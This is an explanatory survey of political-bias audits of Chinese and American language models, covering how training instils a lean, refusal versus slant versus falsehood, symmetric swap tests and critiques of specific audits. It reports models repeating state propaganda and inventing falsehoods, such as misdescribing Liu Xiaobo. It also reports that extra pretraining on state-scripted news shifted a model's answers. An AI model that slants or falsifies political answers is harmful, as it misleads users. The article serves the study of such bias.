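# Testing AI models from rival countries for political bias by the same standard

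## Political bias in AI models and the call for equal standards

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast body of text to write answers to what users type. ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek all run on such models. Hundreds of millions of people now ask them questions, some about matters on which governments and voters disagree. Governments, companies and academic researchers have therefore begun to check whether the answers favour one side. An audit is a structured test of this kind with a reported result. A lean is a consistent tendency to favour one side of a political dispute.

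Much of the auditing involves models from other countries. Reuters reported in July 2025 that officials of the US State and Commerce Departments had been quietly grading Chinese models. They asked the models standard questions in Chinese and English, then scored whether each model engaged and how closely its answers matched Beijing's talking points. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, evaluates American and foreign models, and university teams in Europe, China and Latin America have also run audits.

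An auditor's judgement can also reflect their home country. What sounds like plain fact in Washington can sound like a party line in Beijing, and vice versa, so a test of a foreign model may partly measure how far the model stands from the auditor's own assumptions. The obvious remedy is a symmetric standard, which is easy to agree to but surprisingly hard to carry out. It requires the same verdict on the same behaviour, whichever country built the model and whichever country the question concerns.

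### How a model acquires a lean

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make a language model in stages. They first collect and clean an immense quantity of text, mostly from the internet. In pretraining, the model learns patterns in that text, including grammar, facts, and which words and judgements tend to go together. Political bias can enter at this stage because the internet is not a fair sample of opinion. It overrepresents people who publish more and omits whatever censors delete. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave an American model, Meta's Llama 2, extra pretraining on news articles scripted by the Chinese state. Before this training, the model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. Afterwards, its answer rejected that description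 and used the phrase "people's democracy".

Models can also lean toward American views without any censorship. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) tested ten Chinese and ten American models on two standard surveys of values, and all of them answered more like American people than like Chinese people. This may be partly because English dominates the text on which most models train. The developer's nationality is therefore a poor guide to some kinds of bias.

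In post-training, the next stage, developers show the model examples of good answers and reward it for outputs that people prefer, which turns a program that continues text into an assistant. Someone at a company subject to a particular country's laws has to decide what a good answer about Taiwan looks like. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven pairs of models before and after this stage by describing invented disputes between two countries and asking which side had acted more justifiably. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China after pretraining, but after post-training it preferred China at odds of about 18 to 1. Six of the seven model families moved in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country, with the American and French models turning against China. The sample is small, as seven coin tosses would split at least six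 to one, in either direction, one time in eight. Researchers also still disagree about how much each stage contributes to political bias.

Finally, a company wraps the model in a product with a chat window, web access and often a filter that blocks certain questions or answers. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) study how Chinese chatbot services carry out the censorship that the law requires. American companies also intervene late in the process. Waight and colleagues note that xAI acknowledged that a change to the response software of its chatbot Grok had steered it towards a specific political topic. A model downloaded and run on one's own computer may therefore answer differently from the same model in the company's app, so auditors cannot assume that a result for one holds for the other.

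Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* that design choices can build an ideology into a model intentionally or inadvertently. A political lean therefore does not by itself show that a model is a propaganda tool.

### Three things that audits call bias

The word "bias" covers at least three different behaviours in this literature, and an audit that lumps them together is hard to interpret.

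One form of political bias is refusal, where the model declines to do what the user asked. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, asking each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models BaiChuan and DeepSeek refused 60 percent and about 36 percent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o never refused. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) recounts the best-known American case, from 2023, when users found that ChatGPT would write a poem praising Joe Biden but not one praising Donald Trump. This was political bias because ChatGPT treated the two requests differently; refusing both would have been unhelpful, but it would not have favored either side.

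A model can also answer a question but slant the answer through what it leaves out, what it stresses or its tone. When Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship in China, one Chinese model left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and wrote instead that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law". Lim and Röttger had four models write letters, reports and story outlines about 60 political issues. In English, about 40 percent of the texts that Meta's Llama 3.3, an American model, wrote on China-related issues were mostly or wholly negative, against 27 percent for the Chinese model Qwen-3. On issues concerning the United States, the two were nearly level, at 18 and 19 percent. This comparison can't establish whether Llama is too harsh on China or Qwen too gentle.

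The third behaviour is stating a falsehood that suits a government. Liu Xiaobo was a Chinese writer who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison for calling for political reform. When asked about him, a Chinese model in Pan and Xu's test said he was a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. A clear American example is harder to find. The closest comes from NewsGuard (2025), a company that tracks misinformation, which tested eleven chatbots on false claims then circulating online. The claim they repeated most often was that a Chinese military cargo plane had secretly flown into Iran to help the government there. That claim fits American suspicions of Beijing, but it was a rumour, not a US government position.

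The gap in the record may reflect how the chatbots behave, what auditors have tested for, or both. A test made up of Chinese and Russian falsehoods cannot detect a model repeating an American one.

The distinction matters most when a test scores a model's agreement with a government, as the State and Commerce officials' tests did. An official narrative may be true, false or a matter of judgement. A model that repeats a true narrative has not produced a falsehood, and its answer may not be slanted either.

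### The swap test

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) define bias as inconsistency rather than as having a view. They note that someone who hates cats is not biased against cats if they dislike all animals equally. They test models for this inconsistency by giving them matched requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced a long list of harms when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to do the same for Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique. Either answer might be acceptable on its own, but together they show a double standard.

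An auditor's test can be checked in the same way, by swapping the two countries wherever they appear in its rules and seeing whether the verdict would change. If V(b, m, q) is the verdict on behaviour b by a model from country m when the question concerns country q, the standard is symmetric when V depends only on b. Under such a standard, an American model that glosses over an American abuse gets the same mark as a Chinese model that glosses over a comparable Chinese one.

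*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025) compares DeepSeek-R1 with an OpenAI model but does not test them by an equal standard. It scores answers for Chinese-state propaganda and anti-US sentiment, but has no categories for the equivalents with the countries swapped, American-state propaganda and anti-China sentiment. An answer that repeated a US government talking point would therefore count as clean. DeepSeek may well produce more Chinese propaganda than its rival, and a test of this design can show that, but not which model is more biased.

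Some researchers write questions in which the countries can be swapped. Bladon and Bent wrote scenarios with blanks for the country names, such as one in which a country shoots down another's aircraft for straying into its airspace, and used every pair of countries in both orders. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) did something similar with requests for help in gaining power or taking it from someone else, swapping the nationalities of the user and the person who stood to lose. They tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models and expected each group to favour its own side, but neither did. Models from both countries were more willing to help others take power from Americans than to help Americans take power from others. The effect was small. When the US side was set against the China side, refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points, and swapping two neutral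 countries produced no bias beyond chance. But an auditor who had tested only Chinese models could easily have published the result as Chinese hostility to the United States.

A test can easily swap the countries in an invented airspace incident, but real politics often doesn't allow such a direct swap. There is no American equivalent of Tiananmen Square with the same facts, and "Is the United States an autocracy?" has a different correct answer from the same question about China. A model that answers yes for one country and no for the other therefore hasn't failed the test. The test should hold both answers to the same rule, for instance that an answer about a country's political system should fit the evidence about that system.

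### Where a test can become unequal

Inequality can get into an audit at five places.

1. The models tested. An audit with no home model has nothing to compare the foreign ones with, and a single model makes a poor ambassador. After post-training, Bladon and Bent's four Chinese models ranged from strongly pro-China (Qwen) to slightly negative about China (Yi), so the choice of one over the other could decide the headline.

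2. The topics. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster worked with NewsGuard on 30 questions, all built on false narratives pushed by China, Iran and Russia. That suits a test of foreign propaganda. It says nothing about how the same chatbots handle propaganda from home.

3. The people who write the questions. Lim and Röttger took their China-related issues from American news outlets and their US-related issues from Chinese ones. Among the latter was China's own report on human rights in the United States, a subject that an American team working alone might never have thought of.

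4. The reference point, meaning whatever the auditor compares an answer with. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) presents ten prompts on the sovereignty of Taiwan, on which Alibaba's Qwen3 Max scored zero and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored full marks. To pass, a model has to take one side's position in the dispute. A benchmark that rewarded Beijing's position could turn the ranking upside down without any model changing a word.

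5. The judges, whether people or a judge model, which is a language model that scores the answers of others. A judge brings its own sense of what sounds balanced. Martorell and colleagues used a judge from DeepSeek and checked a sample of its verdicts against one from OpenAI; the two agreed closely in all eight languages.

### Equal tests with unequal results

A symmetric standard treats models equally but can still give them different scores. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US election and found that Twitter was substantially more likely to suspend conservatives. That gap does not by itself show that the rule behind the suspensions was biased, because a neutral rule against misinformation will affect one group more if that group shares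 more misinformation.

*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five Chinese models, five American ones and one European one on identical statements about US-China disputes, in both English and Mandarin. It paired each statement with its reverse, so that a model that agreed with everything would score zero. On a scale from −2 (pro-China) to +2 (pro-US), the Chinese models scored between −1.19 and −0.35, and the American models between −0.28 and +0.52. The lead authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, so it is hard to attribute the stronger lean they found in Chinese models to national loyalty.

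A critic of the finding has to identify a step at which the test treated the two countries differently, and the choice of topics may be one. Three of the seven topics were Taiwan, Xinjiang and the South China Sea, which are all disputes over territory that China claims or governs. None of the seven concerned a US territorial dispute. The choice of topics affects the size of the gap, since the two groups of models differed by 1.50 points on Taiwan but only 0.14 on the role of the dollar.

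## Who tests whose models, and for what

US officials ask Chinese and American models the same questions about China. Chinese regulators also require companies that run chatbots in China to test them on political questions, but the regulators accept answers that the US officials would mark down. American companies check whether their own models lean left or right in American politics. None of these programmes tests whether American models lean towards the United States.

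### American tests of Chinese models

The State and Commerce Department officials whose memo Reuters reviewed had recently tested Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek's R1. They concluded that Chinese models were significantly more likely than American ones to side with Beijing, for instance by backing its claims to disputed islands in the South China Sea. DeepSeek's model often answered questions about Tiananmen Square with stock praise for Beijing's commitment to "stability and social harmony". Reuters gave no scores, so readers can't tell how large the difference was. One State Department official said the departments might eventually publish the results to warn about biased AI from a rival power. That aim is understandable for a foreign ministry, but it gives auditors little reason to write questions about other countries.

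The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made such tests official policy. It called for evaluations of advanced Chinese models for censorship and "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points", as quoted in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025). The work went to CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI's tasks include assessing "malign foreign influence arising from the use of adversaries' AI systems", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. That task does not cover slanted answers from American models. The U.S. Department of Commerce also expects CAISI to represent American interests abroad and to help "ensure US dominance of international AI standards". A body with these goals can still run a sound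 test, but its choice of questions deserves a close look.

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Most of the 19 benchmarks measured skills such as programming and mathematics. CAISI built its own test of political censorship because no standard one existed, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*. The test had 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, in English and Chinese, according to iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*. CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own machines, so the results don't reflect any filter in the company's app.

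CAISI scores answers using "narrative flags", each of which stands for a Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking point. For each question, it calculates the percentage of flagged talking points that the model's answer agrees with. The model's "CCP alignment score" is the average of these percentages over all the questions. An answer that agrees with one of four talking points, for example, counts as 25 percent.

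CAISI reported that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" party narratives as the American models did. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, gives rates of 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese for V3.1, against 2 to 3 percent for the American models. The gap is real, but even in Chinese V3.1 usually did not repeat the narratives CAISI was looking for. The American models' nonzero rates could come from scoring error or from some Chinese state text in everybody's training data.

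A full comparison of the two countries' models would need four numbers:

| | Agreement with Chinese official narratives | Agreement with American official narratives |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | Measured | Not measured |
| American models | Measured | Not measured |

CAISI tested Chinese and American models on misleading Chinese narratives. Its results support the claim that DeepSeek's models repeat these narratives more often than American models do. They can't support the claim that Chinese models are more loyal to Beijing than American models are to Washington, because that would also require testing American models on misleading American narratives. If American models repeated 3 percent of those, the case against DeepSeek would look stronger, but if they repeated 15 percent, the report would need a different headline.

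Eric Hartford, a developer who releases free uncensored models, raised this objection soon after the evaluation came out. His *The Demonization of DeepSeek* complains that CAISI "didn't test U.S. models for U.S. bias". He is plainly partisan and calls the evaluation a "hit piece", but he is right on this point. His claim that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models is weaker, since gpt-oss is open-weight. He also argues that a model trained on Chinese data will naturally reflect Chinese perspectives, and that this isn't a security flaw. That may be so, but users would still want to know about it.

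CAISI repeated the test in late 2025 on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports an alignment score of about 26 percent in Chinese and 7 percent in English, with very low scores in Spanish and Arabic. These figures can't be compared with the 12 percent for DeepSeek V3.1 because CAISI had since added questions and flags. CAISI also ran OpenAI's GPT-5 and models from DeepSeek and Alibaba through the enlarged test, but again only on Chinese talking points.

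The labels for this result are less precise than the measurement. NIST describes Kimi as "highly censored in Chinese", but the score counts agreement with the party, and censorship usually means withholding something. A model could refuse every question and so agree with no talking points. The DeepSeek headline was also about inaccurate and misleading narratives, while the Kimi score is based on talking points, which can be true.

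Three of CAISI's 2026 evaluations do not test for political bias. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026) covers capabilities and cost. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) adds security and safeguards against misuse, such as whether the model will help to write a cyberattack. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), produced jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking. NIST has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

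CAISI's published results don't show party alignment deepening with every new Chinese model. In December 2025, the most censored Chinese model it had tested was still R1-0528, which DeepSeek had released in May, before both V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Kimi was as censored as R1-0528 in Chinese and less censored in English. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department, nevertheless asserts that CAISI has found such a trend in Mandarin, English and other languages. The officials behind the 2025 memo thought something similar, and they may have unpublished data that show a steadier rise.

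*DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, accuses DeepSeek's chatbot of covertly censoring and manipulating information in line with Chinese law. According to the Taipei Times (2025), the committee found that DeepSeek alters or suppresses up to 85 percent of responses to suit the party's narrative. That presumably refers to responses on politically sensitive subjects such as Taiwan, Hong Kong and human rights. The figure is much higher than CAISI's 12 percent largely because it includes suppressed answers as well as altered ones, while CAISI's counts agreement with particular misleading claims.

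Scrutiny has also been unequal in the other direction, with American developers facing more than Chinese ones. The Just Security article points out that Britain's AI Security Institute, which has operated since 2023, had published only on American systems until 2026. These publications were mostly about dangerous capabilities and safeguards rather than politics.

The same article proposes standards that any model, "American or foreign", would have to meet, including a limit on "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". Whether a model meets this limit depends on which country applies it. An American model that repeated Washington's line would pass in the United States whatever it said, because Washington is not a foreign adversary there, but it would fail under a Chinese copy of the standard.

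### What American models face at home

American models do face political tests in the United States, but of a different kind. In July 2025, the month of the AI Action Plan, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma to be excluded. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on writing these principles into contracts. The truthfulness requirement would, on paper, cover a false claim that flatters the United States. But the neutrality requirement concerns political differences among Americans, and neither document requires vendors to test for bias toward a particular country.

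The companies' own tests have the same focus. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) starts from the principle that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". The company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, taken from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural issues such as gender roles and parenting. Each topic has five versions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the charged liberal version asks why "we" are funding "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative version describes the country as "being invaded".

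OpenAI's judge model, GPT-5 thinking, checks each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political stance, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without a good reason. It scores the answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI says the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30 percent. Charged liberal questions led to more bias than charged conservative ones. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias.

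Anthropic published a comparable test of its Claude models in November 2025. The test used pairs of requests on the same topic, one from the left and one from the right, and compared how fully and helpfully the model responded to each. Anthropic also tested competitors' models, all of them American, including ones from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta.

Neither test measures a national lean. Suppose that Democrats and Republicans both assume a particular American air strike was lawful, while most foreign governments disagree. A model that shares the assumption will treat the two parties alike and get an excellent score. A left-right test can't detect the views that both American parties hold, which are the ones a foreign auditor would be most likely to notice.

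The method could also work for topics outside American politics. "Covering one side more than another" is as much a fault in an answer about Taiwan as in one about abortion, and OpenAI says early results suggest that its five kinds of bias are consistent across regions. But it gives no figures, and the detailed evaluation uses only American English. To find a national lean, OpenAI would have to write new questions on which Americans broadly agree and other countries don't.

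### Chinese rules and loyalty tests

In China, political testing is a condition of doing business. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by CEIAS, a Central European think tank that studies Asia, summarises the rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China's Interim Measures of 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to "uphold core socialist values" and prohibit their services from generating content that endangers national security, subverts state power or undermines national unity. Since November 2025, a technical standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has specified a test for these requirements.

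To get approval for a public launch, a company must submit 2,000 test questions. For at least 90 percent of them, the model must either refuse or answer within the limits the state allows. It must also wrongly refuse no more than 5 percent of harmless questions, which prevents companies from passing with a model that refuses everything. Companies must also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed the registration.

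The questions cover discrimination, intellectual property and other people's legal rights as well as loyalty, so a pass mark of 90 percent is not the same as 90 percent agreement with the party. The political questions, however, reward nearly the opposite of what CAISI's test rewards. Beijing allows a model to treat Taiwan as a province of China, but American auditors count that sort of answer against it. A Chinese developer can't satisfy both with the same answer, though a refusal might pass both tests.

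The 5 percent limit may be weaker than it looks. CEIAS notes that the harmless questions are not public and thinks the companies most likely write them themselves. A company could pass easily by choosing questions that have little to do with politics, even if its model refuses innocent questions about, say, the history of elections.

Chinese universities have also built tests. The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, examined C-Eval and CMMLU, two sets of exam questions on which DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and others report their scores. Researchers built both to correct the Western slant of English-language benchmarks, and much of the material is innocuous, such as literature, traditional medicine and traffic rules. But C-Eval also has a section on "Ideological and Moral Cultivation", a compulsory university subject. On one question, the answer scored as correct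 is that Hong Kong's high degree of autonomy comes only from authorisation by the central government.

Another question comes from a mock civil service exam in Hebei province. It presents an argument for Taiwanese independence: everyone under the jurisdiction of the People's Republic is Chinese, the Taiwanese are not under its jurisdiction, so they are not Chinese. The candidate has to choose the analogy that exposes the flaw. The argument is invalid for the same reason that "all dogs are animals, a cat is not a dog, so a cat is not an animal" is invalid. The question has a correct answer, but it is still political because the exam writers chose whose bad argument to use. An auditor who checked only the accuracy of the answer key would miss that choice.

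These exams measure knowledge of the party's doctrine, which isn't the same as belief in it. In C-Eval's results, ChatGPT outscored a model from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI in the categories on party ideology, but that doesn't suggest ChatGPT is more loyal to the party. The China Media Project says the benchmarks show an "insistence on hardwiring" a bias, but concedes that they have no legal force and that it is unclear how much Chinese developers care about them. American benchmarks have national content too. MMLU, the general-knowledge test that developers worldwide have used for years, includes a subject called US foreign policy.

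Chinese researchers have also audited American models. The Tsinghua-led study by Guey and colleagues used a scale from pro-China to pro-US, so it can show a pro-US lean, which CAISI's test can't.

### Audits by companies, think tanks and other governments

NewsGuard's July 2025 audit shows how a test that looks balanced can make an unequal comparison. Lin and Sadeghi tested five Chinese chatbots (Ernie, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Qwen and Yuanbao) on ten false claims that pro-China sources had spread that year. One claim was that Taiwan's president holds a Chinese identity card. In English, the chatbots repeated the falsehoods 40 percent of the time, gave no answer 20 percent of the time and debunked them 40 percent of the time. The "60 Percent Fail Rate" in the audit's title is the sum of the first two figures. In Mandarin, the combined rate was about 67 percent.

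For comparison, Lin and Sadeghi put two of the ten claims to ten Western chatbots. All ten debunked the claim about the identity card, and nine correctly described a Chinese flag-raising on Sandy Cay, a disputed reef near the Philippines, as symbolic. The tenth, Meta's assistant, wrongly said that China had seized the reef. This is a good record, but it rests on two claims, and the Chinese chatbots did not directly repeat the identity card falsehood either. Four replied that Taiwan is part of China, and one returned an error message. Only the reef claim could therefore show the two groups differing in outright falsehood. Lin and Sadeghi report that all five Chinese chatbots called the reef Chinese territory, but not how many said that China had seized it.

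The audit also mixes falsehoods with political positions. Its summary lists "Taiwan is a part of China" among the false claims that the chatbots repeated. Taiwan's sovereignty is disputed, so an answer that gives only Beijing's side is slanted rather than false. Elsewhere, Lin and Sadeghi counted official positions separately and found them in slightly more than half of the Chinese chatbots' responses in each language. They did not count how often the Western chatbots took the position of a Western government.

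Most of the chatbots that Europeans use are foreign, whether American or Chinese, so the usual division into home and foreign models doesn't quite fit. But European auditors have concentrated on the Chinese ones. CEPA, an American think tank, describes three recent assessments. In one, Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service reported that DeepSeek hides key information and inserts Chinese propaganda when discussing Estonia's security. Another, the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, warns that developers who build on Chinese models have struggled to remove the official guidance in them. That is a practical reason to examine Chinese models in particular, since many of the strongest models that European companies can download and adapt are Chinese.

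In the third assessment, the non-profit Policy Genome asked six models from different countries seven questions about the war in Ukraine. *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*, by underreportedchina, reports that the answers in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, but several of DeepSeek's answers in Russian endorsed Kremlin talking points or added misleading details. Seven questions are too few to rank the models, but the choice of models was fairer than in most audits, and the questions were about a war in which neither the United States nor China is a combatant.

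Aleph Alpha, a German AI developer, published a larger test in September 2026. It tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics and found that 17 to 41 percent of answers were balanced, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). In the other cases, the models repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused to answer. These figures depend on what Aleph Alpha counts as balanced, and a score for an American model on American controversies would help readers judge whether 41 percent is low.

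CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories, on topics from cuisine to human rights. On sensitive topics, official Chinese messaging appeared in about a third of Kimi K2.5's answers and about a quarter of DeepSeek V3.2's, whether the country was a friend or a rival of China. When CEIAS asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi's answer soon turned to China's peaceful development under the leadership of the Communist Party.

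The CEIAS experiment swaps the countries in its questions but includes no American model. Its scale, which Anthropic's Claude applied, measures only the intrusion of Chinese content. As CEIAS points out, harsh criticism of the United States would count as clean if it avoided Beijing's phrasing. The lack of an American model does little to weaken the main finding, because it would be very odd for one to answer a question about Australia by praising Congress. But the scale would not detect a subtler American bias, such as judging every country's elections by American expectations.

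Some American researchers have used questions that don't single out either country. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan gave models more than 400 international crises, built to match an academic database of military disputes, and recorded how readily each model chose to escalate. DeepSeek was significantly more hawkish than GPT-4o, but its preferences resembled those of Google's Gemini and a small version of Meta's Llama, as well as Alibaba's Qwen2, so the models did not divide by country. The study's subtitle, "Uncovering DeepSeek's Foreign Policy Biases", names only DeepSeek, though the same results would have justified naming Gemini.

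### Nine audits compared

The table rates nine audits at the five steps where unequal treatment can enter. "Equal" means that the auditor treated the two countries alike at that step. For the question writers and the judge, it means that more than one country was involved, or that a fixed answer key replaced judgement. A dash means no rating. This section has not yet mentioned three of the audits. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) reports an audit by the American company Vals AI. *Analysis of LLM Bias* is the comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high. PowerBench is the test by Martorell and colleagues that swapped the nationalities in requests for power.

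Six of the nine papers tested models from both countries, which is the easiest step to get right and the first thing a reader is likely to check. Only two treated the countries alike when choosing topics, and only two did so when choosing a reference point.

| Audit | Models | Topics | Question writers | Reference point | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and Commerce Departments (Reuters) | Equal | Unequal: China only | Unequal: US officials | Unequal: Beijing's talking points | Unequal: US officials |
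| CAISI (NIST) | Equal | Unequal: China only | Unequal: US agency and partners | Unequal: party narratives | – |
| NewsGuard (Lin and Sadeghi) | Partly: Western chatbots got two claims of ten | Unequal: pro-China falsehoods | Unequal: one US company | Partly: facts mixed with disputed positions | Unequal: the same company |
| Vals AI (Ozerov) | Equal | Unequal: China only | Unequal: one US company | Unequal: Beijing's positions and a Western liberal-democratic view | – |
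| *Analysis of LLM Bias* | Equal: one from each country | Partly: questions from Chinese-language news | – | Unequal: Chinese propaganda and anti-US sentiment | Partly: GPT-4o with human annotators |
| OpenAI | Unequal: its own only | Unequal: US politics only | Unequal: OpenAI | Equal: the same five faults on any topic | Unequal: GPT-5 |
| C-Eval (China Media Project) | Equal: includes ChatGPT | Unequal: Chinese curriculum | Unequal: Chinese exams | Unequal: official answers | Equal: fixed answer key |
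| CEIAS | Unequal: Chinese only | Equal: 37 countries and territories | Partly: a third country's think tank | Unequal: Chinese messaging only | Unequal: Claude |
| PowerBench (Martorell and colleagues) | Equal | Equal: nationalities swapped | – | Equal: the same request with the countries reversed | Equal: DeepSeek, with a check by OpenAI |

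## Deciding what counts as bias

An auditor has to compare an answer with a reference point to call it biased. That might be a list of Beijing's talking points, the verified facts, the middle of a scale, public opinion in a country, human rights law or the answers of other models. The choice of reference point can change the result. Suppose a model writes that hundreds of millions of Chinese people have escaped extreme poverty since 1980. An auditor who counts matches with official narratives could mark the answer down because the Chinese government often makes the same point, while one who checks facts would pass it because it is true.

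### Official narratives and verified facts

An auditor who uses official narratives lists the claims a government promotes and counts how many each answer repeats. CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models work this way. The method is quick, and two people with the same list should get similar scores. It also suits a foreign ministry that wants to know whether another state's messages are reaching its own citizens.

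The home assumption enters through the choice of whose claims to list. A list of Chinese narratives treats agreement with Beijing as suspect and agreement with Washington as normal. It can also miss serious omissions. Sarah Cook, who writes underreportedchina, reports that Estonia's foreign intelligence service asked DeepSeek about the atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha. The model acknowledged international concerns only vaguely and added that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue". Counting narratives would catch the slogan but not what the answer left out, which is the more serious problem. An auditor can improve the list by including both governments' narratives, marking each as true, false or a matter of judgement, and counting only the false ones as errors.

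Verified facts are a better reference point where they are available, because auditors in Beijing and Washington can check the same records. Pan and Xu called an answer "completely inaccurate" if it lacked the key parts of the correct one. An answer about Gao Yu had to say that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her, and an answer about *1984* had to say that it is a novel by George Orwell. In Chinese, DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. BaiChuan's were completely inaccurate only about 8 percent of the time, so an auditor who measured accuracy alone would have thought it as good as the American models, even though it refused far more questions than DeepSeek.

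An auditor's politics can still affect a test of factual accuracy, because the auditor chooses which facts to ask about. Pan and Xu took their questions from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked. These sources make sense for a study of Chinese censorship, but they produce no questions about facts that embarrass the US government. The auditor also decides which facts an answer must include. Few people would object to requiring an answer to mention Gao Yu's arrest, but for a question about an American general, the auditor might have to decide whether a correct answer must mention civilian deaths.

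### The middle of a scale

Many political questions have no correct answer to check against. An auditor can instead rate each answer on a scale between two positions and treat the middle as unbiased, as Guey and colleagues did with a scale from pro-China to pro-US. This method treats both positions alike and gives a simple number.

If neutrality means the midpoint between two positions, someone has to choose those positions. The midpoint between Beijing's and Washington's positions on Taiwan may be far from what most people in Taiwan want. The midpoint also shifts towards any government that adopts a more extreme policy, so a model that was neutral can count as leaning towards the other side even though its answers haven't changed.

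Even a stable middle isn't neutral, because moderate views are a political position too, as Fisher, Appel and colleagues point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025). *Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023), an audit of a model called Delphi, raises the question of whether a neutral model should follow the scientific consensus on climate change or also make room for sceptics. An auditor who puts the consensus at one end of a scale and denial at the other gives a false position equal weight in defining what is neutral.

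A written definition of neutrality at least lets readers see what the auditor meant by it. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used language models to judge the neutrality of articles from Wikipedia and its rival Grokipedia, and gave them a definition based on Wikipedia's own rules. Because that might have favoured Wikipedia, the researchers repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles without the definition. The results were almost always in the same direction. This shows that the exact wording mattered little, but it can't rule out that the judge models had already learned Wikipedia's idea of neutrality in training.

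### The opinions of a country's public

An auditor can also give a model a survey and compare the model's answers with those of real people. The auditor then doesn't have to decide which answers are right, and can use each country's public as a reference point in turn.

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues gave two surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models. The first, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 to 5. The second consisted of 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can be justified, answered on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The researchers compared the models' answers with those of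 about 500 people in each country for the first survey, and 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people for the second.

Each model took the survey 20 times in each of six versions. The versions varied the language, English or Chinese, and whether the instructions told the model that it was Chinese, told it that it was American or did not mention nationality. The researchers adjusted for some respondents' tendency to rate everything high or low, then calculated the cosine similarity between a model's answers and each person's. This is 1 when the two have the same pattern of high and low ratings, around 0 when the patterns are unrelated, and −1 when they are opposite.

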